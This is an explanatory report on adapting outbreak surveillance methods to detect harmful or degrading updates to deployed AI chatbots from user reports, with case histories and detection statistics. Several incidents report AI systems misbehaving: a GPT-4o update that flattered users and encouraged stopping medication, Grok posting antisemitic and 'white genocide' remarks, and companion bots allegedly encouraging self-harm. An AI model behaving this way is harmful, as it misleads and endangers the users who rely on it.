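# Detecting harmful changes in AI models from user reports: what outbreak surveillance can and cannot offer

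## Background: model updates, user reports and outbreak surveillance

Developers of AI chatbots and coding assistants often update their products. When an update makes a deployed system behave worse, engineers call the change a regression. Developers' tests sometimes miss a regression, and users are often the first to notice it. Some of them complain through a feedback button, a support form or a post on social media. Their complaints, ratings and messages, arranged by date, make up a report stream. Anyone who counts the reports each day can check whether that day's total is higher than ordinary variation would explain.

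Health departments have asked that question about illness for over two decades. In syndromic surveillance, they look for unusual rises in early, non-specific signs, such as the symptoms people report in emergency rooms, before any diagnosis is available. They have also measured how many of their alarms were false and how late the correct ones came.

There is almost no such record for AI. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, proposed evaluating deployed AI systems by pooling reports from the public, following the model of the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. They knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use. Human reports are still needed alongside automated monitoring. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI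 cloud services which found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Most figures on how well this kind of detection works therefore come from public health, and applying them to AI requires assumptions.

### What an update can change

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, set during training. The developer also writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), chooses default settings, and runs the software that serves the model to millions of people at once. A change to the weights or to any of these can cause a regression.

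New training changes a model more deeply than any other kind of update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to ChatGPT. It starts from an existing base model and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves, so adding a signal can shift behavior in directions that nobody chose. OpenAI released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, and each update may combine many small adjustments that the company tested separately. The April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o sycophantic (far too eager to please), contained several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

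Other changes leave the weights as they were. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, complaints about the company's coding tool in March and April 2026 stemmed from a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of its messages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that complaints about Claude models in August and September 2025 stemmed from bugs in the serving infrastructure, which at first looked like normal variation. Anyone investigating a rise in complaints therefore needs a log of prompt edits, changed defaults and server deployments as well as a list of model releases.

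### Loss of quality and harmful change

Most of the Claude complaints were about quality. The tool seemed less intelligent, forgot what it was doing and repeated itself, which wasted users' time and money. A harmful change, by contrast, is one where the system starts to encourage delusions, give dangerous advice or abuse its users. The GPT-4o update is an example. Dai and colleagues note that the model encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories.

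Both kinds of complaint arrive through the same channels, and their volume is a poor way to tell them apart. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research in which some users of AI companions grieved when the companion's personality changed. An update that made a companion safer could plausibly draw more complaints than one that made it worse. Users can also like a harmful change. Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI tried the sycophantic model on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it.

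Surveillance that looks for rises in user reports can detect when a model gets worse, but other methods are needed to find harm that was there from the start. For example, a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general alleges that chatbots on Character.ai, a companion service, encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025. If a chatbot did this at a steady rate, the resulting complaints would be part of the normal daily count, and there would be no rise to detect.

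### One day in a health department

Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, in *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, describe how the city collected data on emergency visits in the early 2000s. Each day, 48 hospitals that together handled about 86% of the city's emergency visits sent the health department a file on the previous day's visits. The file listed the time of each visit, the patient's age, sex and home zip code, and the chief complaint, a few words of free text on why the patient had come.

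A program searched those words for key strings and assigned visits to syndromes. A syndrome is a group of related symptoms that can point to an illness or threat; either "cough" or "short of breath" might put a visit in a respiratory group. The department then looked for unusual clusters in each syndrome, across the whole city and by hospital or home zip code. That requires a baseline, the number of visits expected when nothing unusual is happening.

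Each day, including weekends, an analyst spent two to three hours on the data, and a medical epidemiologist, a specialist in how disease spreads through populations, reviewed the output. Results were usually ready before noon. If a cluster looked unusual, staff began following up the same day. They reviewed the patients' ages and complaints, called emergency departments to ask about strange cases or unusual crowding, and sometimes sent investigators into the field. Eight analysts and five epidemiologists took turns covering all the city's syndromic systems, at a direct cost of about $150,000 a year.

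The method has since grown a great deal. *Supporting Healthy Communities*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 84% of US emergency departments send data to the national platform, often within 24 hours of a visit. England's public health agency checked more than 12,000 separate series of counts every day, according to Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* explains that the agency's software distinguished activity that was unusual for the time of year from activity that had recently jumped.

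*Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, CDC guidance by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, says that a statistical deviation can justify an investigation but cannot define an outbreak. People decide whether there is an outbreak, and they weigh how severe the condition is, how easily it spreads, what the health department could do about it and what a response would cost. In England, staff similarly assessed the risk behind each alarm and acted on only a minority of alarms.

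### How far the analogy goes

The parts of this routine have counterparts in the monitoring of an AI system.

| In a health department | For a deployed AI system |
|---|---|
| A patient with a chief complaint | A user who sends a report |
| A syndrome, such as diarrheal illness | A complaint category: reports that describe similar behavior, such as "it agreed with my delusion" |
| A neighborhood | A user group, for example people who share a language, an app version or a type of task |
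| An outbreak | A regression |
| An epidemiologist who telephones the hospital | An engineer who reads the reported conversations and tries to reproduce the fault |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison is justified because data in the two fields have the same defects: the size of the exposed population is unknown, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy. Some pairs in the table match less closely than others, though. Physicians have long known which symptoms tend to occur together, whereas someone has to invent the complaint categories for a chatbot, and a new kind of failure may fit none of them.

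The larger differences are in how the event unfolds. A regression is more like an outbreak from a single source, such as a contaminated water supply, than a disease that passes from person to person. A detector tuned to the slow early growth of a contagious disease would therefore be tuned to the wrong pattern. Complaints about a regression do spread between people, so the number of reports can grow like an epidemic while the fault stays the same size. Dai and colleagues point out that sycophantic answers were widely shared partly because they made funny or inflammatory posts.

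A regression can also start for everyone at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the April update reached them over two days. A sudden jump in reports is easier to detect than a slow rise, but there is no small early phase in which a quick response could spare most people the exposure. The three changes to Claude Code were an exception. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

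A developer can also look up the date a release began, whereas epidemiologists usually have to infer when exposure began from interviews and what they know of the incubation period. Knowing the date lets the developer compare the days before and after a release directly, which is statistically easier than watching indefinitely for a change at an unknown time. Only the developer has this advantage. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance, so an outside researcher reading public posts would have had to infer the start date, much like the health department.

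Finally, a developer can often undo the cause. OpenAI softened the April update with a new system prompt late on a Sunday night, and the next day it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Few public health measures are so quick or so complete, so it seems reasonable for a developer to act on weaker evidence than a city would want before shutting off a water supply. However, restoring the earlier model does not help a person who has already stopped taking a medicine.

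### The measures of performance

Eight terms recur in evaluations of detectors. The examples below use invented numbers for a complaint category that receives about 40 reports on a normal day.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The number of reports to expect on a given day if nothing has changed | 40 reports on an ordinary Tuesday |
| Alert | A count far enough above its baseline to cross the detector's threshold, whatever the cause | The threshold is 60, and 63 reports arrive |
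| False alarm | An alert with no real regression or outbreak behind it | A news story prompted the 63 reports; the model was the same as before |
| Detection delay | The time from the start of the harmful change to the first true alert | The update goes out on the 3rd and the alert comes on the 7th: four days |
| Average run length | The average time a detector runs before it raises an alert; with no real change, the average time to a false alarm | A detector watching an unchanged model alerts about once in 400 days |
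| Sensitivity | The share of real events that the detector catches | It catches 7 of 10 regressions: 70% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alerts that have a real event behind them | 7 of 35 alerts are real: 20% |
| Overdispersion | Day-to-day variation larger than independent random events would produce | Counts average 40 but have a variance of 160, where independent events would give 40 |

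The run length of 400 is a realistic setting, and *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* uses it as the standard for every detector it compares. At that setting, each series produces one false alarm every 400 days on average, and the rates add up across series. A developer who tracked 100 complaint categories would get a false alarm every four days on average, and an agency with 12,000 daily series would get 30 a day.

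Raising the threshold lengthens the run before a false alarm, but it also delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the detector raised an alert 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

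Sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires a second, independent source of information about the events the detector missed. The word also has different meanings in different publications. Buehler and colleagues use it for the share of outbreaks detected, as in the table. Noufaily and colleagues call that share the power of detection and use "sensitivity" for the share of outbreak days on which an alarm sounds, which can be far lower for the same detector.

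Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, depends heavily on what counts as real. Yemen's electronic warning system sent 2,075 alerts in 2013, and staff verified 1,561 of them as true. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* therefore puts the predictive value at 75%. Only six of the true alerts were confirmed outbreaks, or about one for every 346 alerts sent.

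Overdispersion causes false alarms if the threshold is set as though reports arrived independently. If independent reports averaged 100 a day, the variance would also be 100 and the standard deviation 10, and a day with 130 or more would come less than once a year. Noufaily and colleagues simulated series to resemble England's. They gave some of them, including those modeled on out-of-hours consultations for flu-like illness, a variance four times the mean. At that ratio, an average of 100 a day has a standard deviation of 20, and a day with 130 or more comes about once every two weeks even when nothing is wrong.

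## How past changes in model behavior came to light

Ordinary variation in user feedback has already hidden real faults. Anthropic said that in two separate episodes, in 2025 and 2026, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from this variation. In other cases, a company recognized the problem within a day or a weekend. The companies' accounts include enough dates to estimate how long each regression lasted. They do not include daily counts of complaints, so outsiders cannot test how a detector would have performed on the same data.

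### The sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday, three days after the release began, they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt that night and finished restoring the earlier version around Tuesday.

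The new version had done well in OpenAI's tests before release. These included offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version and OpenAI looks at their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI gave the favorable test results more weight than the concerns of a few testers and released the model.

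User ratings were also part of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A detector that watched only the share of thumbs-down ratings would probably not have raised an alarm, because users in the A/B test had liked the model. Written complaints may have been more informative, but OpenAI does not say how much its staff learned from them and how much they learned in other ways, so it is unclear how much credit user reports deserve for those three days.

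### Three bugs in Claude's servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic took weeks to recognize a routing bug that, starting on August 5, 2025, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, reports that the bug misrouted about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After one misrouted request, a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

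Anthropic introduced two more bugs on August 25 and 26. One was a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic reversed the faulty setting on September 2 and has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The other bug was much harder to pin down. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and then picks at random among the likely ones. The model is too large for one chip, so finding the most likely candidates means combining results from dozens of chips. Different steps in this calculation used different numerical precision and sometimes ranked different candidates first, which could cause the best one to be dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025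 after rewriting the code in a way they believed fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top candidates, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated things, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so an engineer who tried to reproduce a user's complaint could easily get a good answer.

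According to Anthropic, users began to complain in early August, and by late August, about three weeks after the first bug, the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. Anthropic's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), first described the faults on September 9, five weeks after the first bug, and credited detailed community reports with helping to isolate them.

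One possible reason the early complaints did not stand out is that the fault affected few users at first. Suppose that the share of users affected equals the share of requests affected, and that affected users complain ten times as often as everyone else. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. A complaint category that normally gets 40 reports a day would then get about 43 when the fault affects 0.8% of users, which is well within ordinary variation, and about 98 when it affects 16%. The baseline may also have been unstable already. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ that the company had had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August, and users presumably complained about those too.

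Negative reports jumped on August 29, and Anthropic knew that complaints were up, but it had no clear way to connect them to any of its recent changes. Staff did not immediately suspect a routine adjustment to traffic. They would have learned little new from an automatic alert that day. A list of recent changes beside the daily complaint counts might have helped more.

The company gave several other reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company normally tries changes on small groups first, but this did not expose the bugs. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. A complaint sent through the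 feedback button was more useful than the same complaint posted on social media, because engineers could read the conversation.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The Claude Code episode began on March 4, 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens, the units of text that count toward their usage limits. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change.

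Users soon began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with notices at startup and a more visible effort setting, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7, after 34 days. Detecting the problem probably took little of that time, because the company knew about the change and heard the complaints. It took a month to conclude that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

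The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, by contrast, was hard to detect. It went live on March 26 and affected only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10, 15 days after the bug went live.

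On April 16, Anthropic added the system prompt line that limited the length of Claude's messages, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. The company was already investigating complaints by then. Staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and staff removed the length limit on April 20. The fault lasted only four days, but that is little evidence of how fast complaints alone would have exposed it, because engineers were already looking for a fault and found this one with a test.

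Anthropic published its full account on April 23, after it had reversed the change to a lower effort setting and fixed the reasoning bug. By April 14, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had told users online about the lower setting, but Fortune (2026) reported that day that Anthropic had declined to answer its specific questions on the record. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's early responses. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and told Fortune that it had documented the causes in full.

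One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that the depth of its reasoning had measurably declined. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms fit the causes the company found. Records like these are much better evidence than an impression that the model has become worse, because they let people compare the same measure before and after a date.

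### Grok's openly harmful answers, 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers many questions in public on the social network X. In February 2025, X users discovered that a change to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped the chatbot from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change.

A more conspicuous failure followed on May 14, when someone changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. For several hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained what had happened, late on May 15. The company promised extra checks on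 prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Another, worse incident began less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update brought some old instructions back into use and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Staff noticed the next morning. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the behavior to a few lines, including instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes xAI thanking X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem.

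There is reason to doubt that a few stray lines were the only cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and that a newer version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's posts when it reasoned about contested issues. The dispute over the cause does not affect the times of the update and the shutdown.

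People caught the Grok failures without statistics because the answers were public and a single one was enough to show that something was wrong. Most conversations with chatbots are private, and a single forgetful or flattering answer proves very little, so the Grok cases are a poor guide to how quickly a company would notice a subtler change.

### The delays compared

Anthropic's reports rarely separate the complaints about one bug from those about another, so some of the dates below are approximate or missing.

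| Change | Went live | First user reports | Company recognized a problem | Fix | Time from change to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Apr. 24, 2025 | No date given | Apr. 27 | New prompt Apr. 27; full rollback about Apr. 29 | About 5 days |
| Claude: misrouted requests | Aug. 5, 2025 | Early August | Late August | Sept. 4; all platforms by Sept. 18 | 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters | Aug. 25, 2025 | No separate date | By Sept. 2 | Sept. 2 | 8 days |
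| Claude: faulty word selection | Aug. 25–26, 2025 | No separate date | By Sept. 4 | Sept. 4 (Haiku 3.5); Sept. 12 (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 days |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Mar. 4, 2026 | Soon after release | Investigation began in early March | Apr. 7 | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Mar. 26, 2026 | No separate date | No date given | Apr. 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | Apr. 16, 2026 | No separate date | By Apr. 20 | Apr. 20 | 4 days |
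| Grok: "white genocide" | May 14, 2025 | Same day | No time given | Same day | Hours |
| Grok: antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025 | July 8 | Morning of July 8 | July 8 | 16 hours |

The times in the last column are longer than the detection delays because they also include the time a company spent finding the cause, deciding what to do and releasing a fix. An earlier alert could have shortened only part of each total. It might have helped most with the misrouted requests, where about three weeks passed before Anthropic opened an investigation, but the fault was also smallest and hardest to detect during those weeks.

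How long a fault lasts seems to depend more on its severity and visibility than on the number of people affected. Grok's failures lasted hours and the GPT-4o update lasted days, while faults that made Claude somewhat less competent for some users lasted weeks. This is only a rough pattern, because the cases are few and involve different companies.

### Complaints without a confirmed regression

Users also complain in large numbers when no one can find a corresponding fault. In August 2024, many people said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison republished, Anthropic replied that its initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had not changed the model or the software that ran it.

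OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints in October 2025. After it launched a new model for its coding tool, Codex, on September 15, more and more users said that the tool was performing worse. The company's own usage and its main product figures showed no such decline. It assigned a team to the question full-time for a week and moved its employees onto the same setup as its customers. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

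The team also found that people were using Codex differently. More sessions ran long enough for the program to summarize the conversation and start again from the summary, and its answers got less accurate each time it did so. Users were also connecting more outside tools. A person could therefore get worse results from a model that had not changed. Some complaints described a real experience but suggested the wrong cause. For example, users said that tasks took much longer, although the measured response time had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt.

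In September 2026, praise for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, gave way within days of its release to complaints that it had been "dumbed down", according to 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Users in China said OpenAI was passing their requests to weaker models. The article reports that OpenAI had started to fix the problem, but it quotes no statement from the company. The article's evidence is a new version of the app, released on September 15, which some users said had helped a little.

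Users tested Astra with a website that guesses which model is really answering. It relies on the fact that language models asked for random numbers tend to favor certain ones, in a pattern that differs from model to model. Results from such a test could support the claim about weaker models if someone collected them systematically and checked how often the test was wrong, but the article gives no such figures. It also says that such complaints follow nearly every major release, so a rise in complaints in the weeks after a launch would be weak evidence of a fault.

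The evidence about Google's Gemini is a poll by the website Android Authority. After a series of Reddit threads claimed that Gemini was getting "dumber", the website asked its readers whether it had become worse in recent months. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports more than 1,200 votes by early November. Over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no and 14.6% were unsure; the rest did not use Gemini. Readers chose whether to vote, and those with a grievance had more reason to do so. The poll had no separate answer for readers who thought Gemini had improved, and there was no earlier poll to compare it with. The article includes no reply from Google and no measurement of Gemini's performance.

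The waves of user reports about Astra and Gemini are unconfirmed, but no one has ruled out a real problem with either model. A company's first denial is not strong evidence that nothing was wrong, since Anthropic later confirmed problems with Claude Code that its tests had initially failed to reproduce.

It can also be hard to tell when a wave of complaints began or ended. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks* (2026), one customer who used GPT-5.5 heavily described a decline "over the past week or so" but could not say exactly when it had started. Complaints can continue after a repair. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* describes people still complaining about Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic's last fix. Some faults may have remained; one Reddit user reported that the length limit was still in Claude Code's prompt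 after Anthropic said it had removed it. Another possible explanation is that people who have come to distrust a tool notice more of its ordinary mistakes. Counting complaints cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether companies use statistical alerts

In explaining these incidents, none of the companies described a statistical alert on user feedback, with a baseline, a threshold and a known false alarm rate. They may have such systems and not write about them. But Anthropic admitted that it could not connect complaints to its recent changes, which suggests that, at least in 2025, it had no well-developed system of this kind.

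The Codex team came closest to outbreak surveillance. It improved the command that users type to send feedback, so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. It also encouraged more people to use the command, so that there would be enough reports to detect anomalies in any cluster of servers or type of hardware. A health department that looks for disease clusters by neighborhood has the same aim and the same difficulty, because dividing reports among many groups leaves only a few in each. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day, but *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* does not say how large an anomaly would have to be before anyone acted on it.

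The same team tried a method that does not rely on complaints. It trained statistical models to relate the hourly share of users who kept using Codex to features of their requests, such as the software version, operating system and hardware. The results gave some support to tests that had shown slightly worse performance on older machines, and OpenAI took those machines out of service. Such data include people who leave without complaining, but the method could miss a regression like GPT-4o's because a flattering chatbot might keep its users longer.

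Other companies' plans relied mostly on better testing and closer human attention. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users and build tools to investigate feedback faster. In 2026 it added more gradual releases and broader tests for every prompt change. OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch.

### Regressions that nobody noticed

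The table can include only regressions that someone noticed and that the company traced to a cause and then wrote about publicly. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its systems. The fault its engineers worked around in December 2024 appears in that report only as background to the later bug.

The record of known cases is most likely to omit small, brief or intermittent faults, changes that users liked, and faults in work that no one is watching. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ observed that a drop in quality is obvious to someone talking to Claude Code, but that in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later. As AI systems do more work without a person present, users may report a smaller share of regressions when they happen.

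A bug in Codex went unfixed for 100 days. On October 1, 2025, OpenAI released a version that removed certain settings before the program had fully started. For some users, tools that Codex ran could no longer find the fast mathematical libraries or graphics chips they needed, and they switched to slower methods without any error message. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch (2026) measured one calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.24 seconds without it. The bug was present throughout OpenAI's October investigation, but the team did not find it. Fitch, a user, traced the cause and reported it on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

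That is almost three times the longest delay in the table. The fault was in the program around the model and slowed its tools, so this case is not quite comparable with the others, but the fault would have stayed unknown longer if one user had been less persistent. Regressions that no one traces have no end date, so the real delays are probably longer, on average, than the recorded ones.

Nobody can calculate sensitivity or positive predictive value from the incidents on record, because nobody has counted the regressions that companies missed or compiled a full list of complaint waves with a finding on each. The cases here became public because they were dramatic, they affected popular products or a company chose to explain them, so the ratio of confirmed to unconfirmed waves is almost useless for estimating how often a rise in complaints reflects a real fault.

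## Turning user reports into a rate that can be monitored

Suppose a coding assistant starts to forget its instructions on a Monday. One user notices that evening, puts up with it for a day and complains on Wednesday. Before the complaint can contribute to an alert, someone has to work out which category it belongs to, whether it repeats an earlier complaint, which day it should count toward and how many people used the assistant that day. A mistake in any of these steps can make the complaint rate appear to rise when the model has not changed, or hide a rise when it has.

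### Where the reports come from

Few people use rating buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. Users upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%.

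Even if users rate only 0.6% of answers, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day would collect 600,000 ratings a day, so ratings are too scarce mainly for small products and rare faults. The bigger problem is that reviewers can't tell from a thumbs-down what went wrong, and users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that harms them, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Written feedback contains more information, but much of it doesn't report faults. In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected every feedback message that users sent to six services of the Chinese platform WeChat in one year, more than 50 million. They read 10,000 and found that 4,450 did not report a fault. Some people asked about the daily limit on money transfers or requested a yawning emoji, and one wrote that their boss was dissatisfied with their work. The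 share of messages about faults was highest for WeChat's main messaging service, which makes people choose a category before they can write. This may discourage those with no fault to report. A developer who redesigns a feedback form should therefore expect the baseline to change.

Support tickets are fewer and usually more detailed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest. The people reporting included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, but it was often users who noticed wrong or low-quality output. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed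 since.

Public posts are the only large source of user reports that outsiders can read, and they often mix several complaints. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks what Reddit users discussed before and after new models came out. After the release of Claude 4.1 in 2025, the share of discussion about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points. Anthropic had a real bug at the time, but it was also introducing weekly usage limits, which many customers disliked.

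Incident databases collect accounts of harm, mostly from the news. Mengesha and colleagues note that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events and reports in English. They are also small and often slow. The public AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI system, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that incidents with self-driving cars were reported after an average of 170 days, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

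Apart from the figures for incident databases, the delays in this table are estimates from how each channel works.

| Source | Volume | Delay | Likely biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Large in total, but a small share of answers | Minutes | Strong reactions; approval of flattery |
| Written feedback | Thousands of messages a day for a large service | Minutes to days | Messages unrelated to faults; effects of the form's design |
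| Support tickets | Low | Hours to days | Business customers; failures that stop work |
| Public posts | Variable, with sudden surges | Hours to days | Publicity and repetition; posts that no one can match to a conversation |
| Incident databases | A few incidents a month on any one subject | Days to months | Dramatic events; news in English |

### Sorting free text into categories

*Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City*, by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, describes a program that searched emergency-room complaints for key words. The program had to recognize common misspellings and abbreviations, such as "SOB" for shortness of breath. It counted each visit toward only one syndrome. If a complaint matched several, the program chose the one highest on a fixed list, which ranked respiratory illness above fever and fever above vomiting, so a patient with a cough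 and a fever counted as respiratory. It put anyone with a "stuffy" nose in a separate category to keep ordinary colds out of the respiratory count.

The method needed few resources and was easy to inspect, but it made obvious mistakes. For example, it counted "denies fever" as a fever until staff investigating an alert noticed and corrected the code. It also could not classify the 4.1% of records where the complaint was blank or uninformative. Most of these came from nine hospitals, where they made up 11% to 30% of records, so the gaps in coverage were concentrated in particular places.

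Keywords work less well for complaints about a chatbot, because people describe the same fault in very different words. A language model can sort messages by meaning. Nam and colleagues used one to label the tone of each message a developer sent after receiving an answer, reasoning that an annoyed reply is a form of feedback. They found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of exchanges, more than 13 times as many as had a rating. Their first attempt labeled many pasted error messages as angry, much like counting "denies fever" as a fever, so they added a step to separate the developer's own words from pasted text.

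Two researchers then checked 50 messages of each kind by hand. They agreed with the model on 85% of the negative messages, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. Because the model had labeled most messages neutral, a 25% error rate in that group could mean it missed more feedback than it found.

A classifier that misses some complaints does less damage than one that adds unrelated messages to the category. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out messages about faults. In tests it found 86% of them and, judging from its other scores, wrongly accepted about 8% of the unrelated messages. Suppose a developer gets 2,000 messages a day, 40 of which describe a certain fault, and an update raises the 40 to 80. The table shows how error rates like these would affect the count, assuming reports arrive independently.

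| Classifier | Normal count | Count after the update | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 40 | 80 | 6.3 standard deviations |
| Misses 14% of the real complaints | 34 | 69 | 5.9 standard deviations |
| Also accepts 8% of the other messages | 191 | 226 | 2.5 standard deviations |

The real complaints have doubled in every row, but in the last row the count rises by only 18%, so a conservative detector might not raise an alert. Overdispersion would make the rise even harder to detect.

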